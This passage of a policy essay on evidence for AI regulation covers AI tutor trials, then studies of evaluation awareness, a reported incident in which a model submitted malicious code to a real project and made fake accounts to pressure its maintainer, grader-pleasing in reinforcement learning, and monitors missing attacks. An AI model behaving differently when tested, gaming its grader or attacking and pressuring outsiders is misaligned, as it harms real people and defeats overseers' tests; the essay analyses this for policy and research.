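There is little sign of reflexivity. A programmer who had read the first paper and believed it should have minded working without AI less, not more. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which is the best hint that the paper affected anyone. METR suspects that they remembered how badly the programmers in its trial had misjudged the effect. They may also do work that AI helps with less. Even if the paper did influence their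 survey answers, that is very different from changing how fast anyone works.

The distinction affects what a regulator should do with an old result. If readers' reactions to the paper had overturned its finding, keeping the next result secret might have kept that result valid, but secrecy does not prevent drift.

### Will it work here?

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie point out that a trial shows that a policy worked where it was tested, while an official needs to know whether it will work in another place. They discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers advice about feeding their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh did little good. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi families the husband bought the food and the mother-in-law decided who ate it, so advising the mother was not enough. The advice needed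 what Cartwright and Hardie call a support factor, in this case a mother who controlled the food.

The tutor trials have support factors too. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside company to write and mark the tests.

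In lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. Teachers had a day's training, and each of the 12 schools had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. Classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than Google had asked for.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the Tennessee trial, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools. Students used the practice website Khan Academy, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo, in their existing remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. According to Chalkbeat, students had to open the tutor themselves, and most seldom did.

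Lack of training does not obviously explain the difference. *AI-Powered Tutoring*, which appears to be the registered plan for the Tennessee trial, included compulsory teacher training, a project manager and weekly progress meetings. A more likely explanation is that a student in Sierra Leone could not easily get through the lesson without using Gemini, while a student in Tennessee could finish the exercises and ignore Khanmigo. If so, a ministry should ask who will decide during lessons whether students use the tutor.

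Other trials partly support this. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) reports large gains from better supervision and support in 83 boarding schools in northern India, all with access to Khan Academy. But adding an adult is not always enough. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI platform for teaching literacy to younger children. Children who used it alone averaged two to five minutes a week, and nearly half of those assigned to work alone never used it. Encouragement from an in-person tutor added only one to four minutes a week. At five minutes a week, a child would need about five school years to reach the 15 hours that classes in Sierra Leone averaged in one term.

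Who the students are also matters. In Sierra Leone, the gain was larger for students who had started out stronger, by 0.195 for each standard deviation in their first test. If z is a student's distance from the average in that test, in standard deviations, the expected gain is roughly

gain = 0.26 + 0.195z.

For a student one standard deviation below average, this formula gives about 0.06. Researchers can use such a formula to adjust a result for a place with weaker or stronger students. The Tennessee trial involved low-performing students and found a gain of almost exactly 0.06, but the match is probably a coincidence. A student who is behind in Tennessee may know more mathematics than an average student in rural Sierra Leone. The formula also assumes that students get the same lessons, but the Tennessee students hardly used their tutor.

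Part of a tool's effect may also come from how well it fits the course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams, on which students could not easily have used AI. A university that bought one general tool for all its courses could not assume the same gain. Researchers could test how much the fit matters by randomly assigning sections of the same course to one kind of tool or the other and giving every section the same exam.

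The Sierra Leone result is still useful elsewhere, as a prediction that depends on many conditions. A ministry that copied the programme in twelve schools could probably afford twelve monitors. If it extended the programme to every school in the country and dropped the monitors to save money, it would be trying something that nobody had tested.

### Faster trials and standing panels

An AI product can change even during a short trial, so running trials faster doesn't fully solve the problem of drift. Google ran one such trial, arguing that schools have to make decisions about AI now and that short trials can inform them in time. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, and continued the trial because ordinary classrooms would have got the update too.

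Whether a model update spoils a trial depends on who gets it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had tested how AI affects what people can do. If everyone in the AI group gets the new model at once, they explain, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but the result describes a product that changed during the trial. If some get it earlier than others, the group is no longer receiving the same treatment. Researchers may not know that a model has changed, and one found that a model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update. A developer could keep an old version available for the trial, but the researchers would then be studying a version most users no longer used.

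Quick studies cannot measure long-term effects. An eight-week trial, for example, cannot show whether students remember the mathematics a year later, or whether they stay keen on the tutor once it is no longer new.

For dangerous uses of AI, an out-of-date result can be worse than none. Seven of the sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were about misuse by attackers. Suppose a trial finds that novices with a chatbot plan a biological attack no better than novices with a search engine. Two years later, the same novices may have a better model and far more practice with it, so a reassuring result tends to understate the risk as it ages. One interviewee complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they would do a few years after its release. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release needs to know how well users would do in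 those later years, and a trial today can give only a lower estimate of that.

Standing panels, which keep measuring instead of starting afresh, cope better with changes in AI and its use. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. Students who join in the spring may differ from those who joined in the autumn, so a fair test of a new tutor compares its students with others who joined in the same months.

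METR hopes instead to survey the same workers repeatedly. In 2026 the median respondent predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could compare that prediction with what respondents report then. But only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who keep answering for years may be even less typical. The survey could therefore measure a trend accurately among its respondents that doesn't hold for other workers.

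Timing engineers on a fixed set of tasks is cheaper. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes doing this with 50 tasks for each new model, for about $10,000 a round. Each round would need new engineers, because people remember how they solved a problem. The tasks would also slowly stop resembling real work, as programmers hand some of their work to AI and take on things they would never have attempted without it.

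### Records of use

Researchers can study records of how people use AI without asking anyone to give it up. At METR, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on how much it helped them. Such records cost little to collect and cover people's real work, including the tasks that METR's volunteers held back. However, they don't show how the same tasks would have gone without AI.

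Researchers can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day to its products in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job, but infers that AI coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this inference, which rests on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. *Vibe Coding* gives reason to doubt that assumption. It cites records from 22,000 programmers at many companies, in which individual output kept rising, but the time spent checking code and the number of bugs per programmer rose several times faster.

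AI companies hold the most useful records and decide how much of them the public sees. Because of Anthropic's redactions, an official who reads METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research has to take METR's word for much of the argument. That may be reasonable, but the official is then trusting an inspector rather than relying on a finding that others can check.

### Experiments on technology that does not exist yet

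Researchers can run trials or collect records only once people are using a technology. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose starting earlier, by simulating a future technology and running experiments on how people respond to it. For example, in their own studies of driverless cars, published from 2016 onward, participants wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. Other researchers have had actors or hidden operators play the machine. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss whose decisions came from experimenters watching through cameras.

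An ordinary finding tends to become less accurate as the world moves away from the conditions of the study. Rahwan and colleagues hope their findings will instead become more accurate as the technology they simulate arrives. Several things could prevent this. People may not know how they would behave with something unfamiliar. The technology may turn out differently from what the study described, as with surveys twenty years ago that asked about using nanotechnology to improve the brain. Society may also change in the meantime. For example, the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

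Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that already exist as prototypes, and modest effects that appear quickly. They would study AI one application at a time. This is sensible, but it rules out experiments on the largest changes AI might bring, and so leaves out much of what worries people. They also say that their driverless-car research informed policy recommendations and later laws. That shows officials found the research useful, but it doesn't show that its predictions were right. Researchers could test the method by publishing their predictions and checking them against what people do once the technology is on sale.

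Some AI safety questions are narrow enough to test. For example, before a government department lets AI agents make payments, it could have a hidden person play a more capable agent and count how often staff approve a payment they should have stopped. The experiment would show how staff respond to a persuasive agent, but not whether a real agent would try to persuade them, because the hidden person would be following a script.

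## What changes when the AI system itself reacts to study?

A real AI agent, unlike a hidden person playing its part, may act differently because researchers are testing it. This reactivity can make a test result wrong on the day of the test. AI can also change through a form of reflexivity that affects only later models, because developers train new models on text that includes papers, news stories and fiction about how AI behaves. Both matter to a regulator who relies on tests before release, though reactivity has been the bigger problem so far.

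### Evaluation awareness and the Hawthorne effect

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

Social scientists call the human version the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers began experimenting on working conditions in 1924. In the textbook story, output rose each time they changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention. In 2011 the economists Steven Levitt and John List reported that they had found the original lighting data and that it did not show this pattern, only hints of a weaker effect. People repeated the story for decades because it was plausible. The claim that AI models behave well only when watched is also plausible, so it needs checking against data.

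The comparison between AI models and workers under observation is useful but inexact. Workers who behave better when watched usually have a reason, such as keeping their jobs. A model can give cautious answers without such a motive if training rewarded them on prompts that resemble safety tests. People also get used to an observer, so researchers often wait until they relax, but waiting doesn't help with a model that starts every test with no memory of the last one.

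### How often models recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. It warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things, and researchers have to measure each of them. In *EvalDetectBench*, the best recent measurement of recognition, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each one came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing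 would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores are probably an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted during a test. They also depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models rated conversations written by one of Anthropic's models as especially natural, and which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. A company could therefore make its model look more or less aware by choosing different examples of real use.

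Smaller models that anyone can download are worse at recognising tests. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that 24 beat chance, with a best score of 0.714. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose, so much of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests came from recognising the layout of exam questions.

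Models rarely mention that they have noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they examined. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no hint that it had noticed a test, and models were not reliably more likely to mention a test when the signal was stronger. So a regulator cannot measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks in fewer than 5 per cent of answers for 11 of 15 models, but this is weak evidence that those models had not noticed the tests.

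### How much their behaviour changes

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without a sentence describing the situation. On average the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests and 13 per cent of those with a warning that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance fell slightly further, to 12 per cent, when the prompt described the situation as real, so the Hawthorne effect may not explain the drop. Perhaps both sentences made the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one. Most models hardly reacted, and the added sentence made a statistically significant difference in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording.

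Heidari and colleagues review several other studies, which disagree about how a model's behaviour changes when it states in its reasoning that it is in a test. One found little effect on open models. Another found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that they made models break rules in secret less often. The results may differ partly because models distinguish between kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single overall rate of awareness is misleading, because taking a prompt for a test of ability has different effects from taking it for a test of safety.

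Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading company's new model was misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' intentions). The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator did not trust the results. Declining was honest, but it meant that anyone deciding whether to release the model had no outside assessment to rely on.

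### The UK institute's replay

The most informative case so far began with an accident in July 2026, during an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Anthropic's Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It called the maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise's designers had invented the person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody suffered real-world harm.

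The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, and produced the kind of summary that models use to continue long tasks.
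2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from there, 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

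Correcting the model's mistake about the target was not enough to stop it, although an explicit ban mostly worked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. In 12 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was correct.

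Mythos 5 mistook real life for a test and behaved badly, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave well. Testers have sometimes caused the same confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after testers had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The mistake also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI that implies its models reason that they are in a simulation in about one in 130 of the real tasks its staff give them.

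AISI then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

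Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, possibly because the company fixed the problem. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from each cause. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might attack less often if it believed its targets were real. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what it thinks is being tested.

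### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model score the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Developers can produce the second kind without meaning to, unlike a company that tunes its model to a benchmark.

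In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. They repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run.

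| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they do indicate what reinforcement learning can do when nothing counteracts it. The 9 per cent should worry a regulator more than the 87, because someone who tested only the copy with the lower figure would conclude that the model usually keeps its promises, when it was mostly following what it had learned about the grader. A more realistic test might not help much, because a model can act as if a grader is present even when nothing about the task looks like a test.

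### Learning from stories about AI

Højmark and colleagues changed how a model behaved by training it on documents about its grader. Ordinary training text also contains a lot about AI, much of it alarming. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings about dangerous AI could help make AI dangerous, much as a rumour ruined a sound bank in Merton's example.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. One version learned from ordinary internet text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. One version's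 documents showed the AI behaving badly, and the other's showed it behaving well. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. They based one scenario on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
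|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, including on questions that none of the documents were written to match. The evidence that negative documents do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and on the other questions the negative documents made no difference. Still, the improvement from removing text about AI suggests that ordinary discussion of AI had some bad influence.

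Developers train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time and the positive version 9 per cent. The version trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on clearer examples of it.

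AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had already answered critics who said such scenarios could cause what they warn about. It argued that later training matters much more than internet text, since Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like a robot from a film. It pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents about Claude cheating at tasks. The model cheated more, but most of the effect disappeared after ordinary later training. It also argued that one more story hardly matters among everything ever written, and that developers could filter out harmful stories if they turned out to have an effect.

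The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the result for Tice's negative version supports it. The positive version kept most of its advantage, which counts against the broader claim that later training outweighs the effects of earlier training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect lasts in a more capable model. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on Tice's positive documents, one on the negative documents and one on neither, then trained all three to reason. On Tice's own questions, the three still differed in the expected order, though by less. In tests based on conversations, the copies trained on positive and negative documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did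 not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI used fewer documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) against 5.5 billion, so adding more might have worked better. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added documents only in the last tenth of training. I give more weight to OpenAI's tests of agents, because Mythos 5 showed that a model can answer a question about an attack correctly and then carry out the attack. The case for asking people to write less about dangerous AI is therefore weak. Developers choose the training text and can add better examples themselves, which would take few resources even if it helped only a little.

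Descriptions of safety tests may be a more serious problem than stories about evil machines. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and others in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work got safer scores on safety tests, without mentioning that they were being tested. If that holds for the largest models, publishing test details could make the next model's result less reliable. Researchers would still need to publish enough for others to check their work, but they could keep the particular questions private. The studies of positive documents have the same problem. OpenAI noted that it had not checked whether such training improves a model's behaviour or only its ability to recognise tests.

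### Are AI models interactive kinds?

AI models are partly like Hacking's interactive kinds, which change in response to being classified. Researchers describe how models behave, those descriptions enter the training text, and later models may behave differently enough to need new ones. Tice's models responded to descriptions of AI when a prompt told them they were AI assistants. In this respect they are closer to Hacking's patients than to his bacteria, whether or not they experience being a self.

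But the change mostly occurs in a different model from the one researchers described. A developer can also interrupt the process by removing the description from the training text, whereas a psychiatrist could not keep a diagnosis out of the newspapers that patients read.

AI systems also differ from people in a way that makes experiments easier. A criminologist can only ask a burglar whether he would have turned back had he known somebody was at home, and his answer may be no more reliable than Mythos 5's. But Järviniemi and colleagues could return Mythos 5 to the same moment 225 times and vary the information it had. Højmark and colleagues could give opposite beliefs to copies of one model, and Tice and colleagues could control their models' training data from the start. METR's second trial failed partly because programmers refused to work without AI, but researchers can run copies of a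 model without having to recruit them.

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Researchers studying factory workers have no equivalent method. For the most capable commercial models, though, only the company and people it gives access to can make these adjustments.

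These controls have limits. A replay is a simulation, and AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often reasoned that it was in one. Results for one model may not hold for its successor, as the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows. Researchers also cannot rerun the companies and users around the model, so the controls reveal little about how an industry will respond to a rule.

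### What a regulator should conclude from a test

A regulator should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one. A model that attacks an outsider in a realistic exercise may well do so in real use. This holds even if the model wrote that the outsider was simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about a real person.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often the model recognised the test. Suppose it recognises a share r of its test runs and never misbehaves in those, but otherwise misbehaves at its usual rate h. The test will then measure

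m = (1 − r) × h.

If r is 0.8 and the measured rate m is 1 per cent, the usual rate is 5 per cent. The same problem affects a perfect record. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n independent runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 1 per cent. But if the model had recognised the test in 90 per cent of those runs (an invented figure), only 30 of them would count, and the limit would be 10 per cent. If it had recognised the test in all of them, the regulator could learn nothing from the record about behaviour in real use. This is the pessimistic case, since some studies found that recognising a test makes little difference.

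Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness alongside safety scores, and a regulator could make this a condition of accepting the scores. A single awareness score would not be enough, because Nayan and colleagues found that how well a model recognises tests is only weakly related to most measures of how its behaviour changes. Companies should also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI already builds some of its tests from ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, which makes those tests harder to distinguish from real use.

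After release, whoever monitors the model should check its actions as well as its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made the attack look legitimate.

Some protections do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. A regulator could similarly allow a hospital's AI agent to draft prescriptions but not issue them. If the model recognises most tests, this limit would probably protect patients better than repeating the tests.

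## How much must be known before acting?

A rule that lets a hospital's AI agent draft prescriptions but not issue them is easy to defend with little evidence, because it costs little and the hospital can drop it later. A law requiring every large developer to get a licence is harder to defend, because it could cost billions and a legislature would have to vote on it before anyone knew how much harm it would prevent.

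### Acting early or waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission of the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

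Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Governments removed lead from petrol long after most of the world's cars had come to run on it, though the last country, Algeria, stopped selling leaded petrol only in 2021. With AI, some choices become hard to reverse much sooner than others, so it helps little to ask whether it is "early" or "late" to act on AI as a whole. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, so the best chance to prevent misuse of that model ends on the day of release. A school that lets pupils use a chatbot, by contrast, can reverse that decision next term.

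Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put a similar problem at the centre of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their "evidence dilemma" is the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that a bad policy can too. From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin, because it had caused tumours in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism behind those tumours does not operate in people, but the requirement lasted until 2000.

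Suppose a safety law would cost $1 billion, and officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will cause a $40 billion disaster unless prevented, and the law has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected cost of legislating now, in billions of dollars, is 1 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 40) = 5. Officials could instead wait a year for a study that settles whether the danger is real, and legislate only if it is, but the disaster might happen during that year.

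| What officials do | Chance of disaster during the wait, if the danger is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never legislate | – | $8 billion |
| Legislate now | – | $5 billion |
| Wait for the study | 10% | $4.6 billion |
| Wait for the study | 50% | $6.1 billion |
| Wait, learn nothing, legislate anyway | 10% | $5.4 billion |

With these figures, legislating now is better than doing nothing if the chance that the danger is real is above 5 per cent, so the officials do not need to be sure of it. Whether they should wait depends on how soon the harm could come and whether they would learn anything during the year. The example assumes that they could repeal the law if it proved useless. If the law would stay for decades, as the saccharin warning did, its total burden is greater and the case for waiting is stronger.

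### What counts as enough evidence

Three groups of researchers published views in 2025 on how much must be known before acting, and they disagree less than one might expect. In *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and nineteen colleagues argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could, for example, protect outsiders who test models in good faith and require developers to disclose more about their safety practices.

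In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) goes further and wants policymakers to give special weight to scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on accumulated evidence. Nobody has a process for reaching such agreement about AI policy, so Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, develop one modeled on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors seek agreement by discussion instead of voting and use fixed terms for how likely something is when they are unsure.

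The climate panel publishes a full assessment about every five years. METR recently found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about seventeen times between two assessments. An AI panel would have to work much faster, or keep to questions whose answers change slowly, such as which reporting rules produce honest reports. It might also struggle to stay independent, since NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, as Bommasani acknowledges. A government can also have good reason to act without a consensus, as in the invented example, where a 20 per cent chance of danger was enough.

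Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can be used to delay action. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release, and researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than new ones. A government that insists on proof will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are new or that companies keep hidden. Both that paper and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draw on the history of tobacco. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but in public they stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

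Tobacco companies demanded more evidence in bad faith, but anyone who had demanded more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have been right. A company's position on rules that would produce the evidence can help officials tell whether its demand is sincere. They have good reason to suspect a company of stalling if it wants proof of harm before any regulation but also opposes a duty to report accidents. Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to generate evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

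Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. Its definition of evidence is the broadest, covering history, simulation and theory as well as observed harm. It gives the example that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The bomb's history partly supports this. The United States used the uranium design on Hiroshima without a full test because physicists were so confident in it, but the country tested the more complicated plutonium design first. Theory can replace observation when the theory is good, but no theory of how companies or voters respond to AI is nearly as good as nuclear physics.

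The report also argues from history that the chance to make good rules does not last. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about its security by the 1970s, and in 1988 the student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Officials dealt with such incidents separately, and by the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove.

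But in all three of the report's main cases (the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels), the early warnings were correct. A fairer sample would include false alarms. In 1976 the United States set strict rules for experiments that combine the genes of different organisms, then relaxed them in steps over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Acting early on that false alarm did fairly little harm because officials could loosen the rules quickly.

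The three groups therefore agree on laws that make companies reveal more. California passed one three months after the report appeared. The groups give less guidance on whether to adopt burdensome rules, such as licences or bans, when evidence is thin. The most defensible answer is that a government should need more evidence the more burdensome a rule is and the harder it is to undo. A plausible danger is enough to justify a duty to report accidents, but a permanent ban on publishing model weights needs much more evidence. A temporary ban might not need as much.

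### What evidence reaches American regulators

US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence people cite in these comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI consultations by ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages and near-identical campaign letters. They used a language model to find the citations in each comment, and checked its results against comments they had marked by hand.

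In comments of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, universities and civil society groups cited more than nine, and individuals cited two or three. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited considerably more law and government material. About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter reliably cited more of them than another.

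Tran and colleagues considered the theory of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. They found little sign of this in the comments. But they argue that citing so little evidence conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delay tactic.

That last inference is weak. The business group includes any firm that commented, not only AI developers, and a firm that cites nothing may be reporting what it knows from its own work. The study counted citations without judging whether they supported the claims, and it could not measure whether regulators paid attention. It also describes civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's choices, because they cite many kinds of source. But citing many kinds of source doesn't show this, since a campaign can cite statutes,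 journal articles and news reports that all favour the same bill.

The finding on self-citation may be more useful to an agency. More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 55 per cent of all such citations. Those 38 included universities and charities as well as companies. An agency could ask commenters to mark which of their sources they wrote or paid for.

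### When safety work does harm

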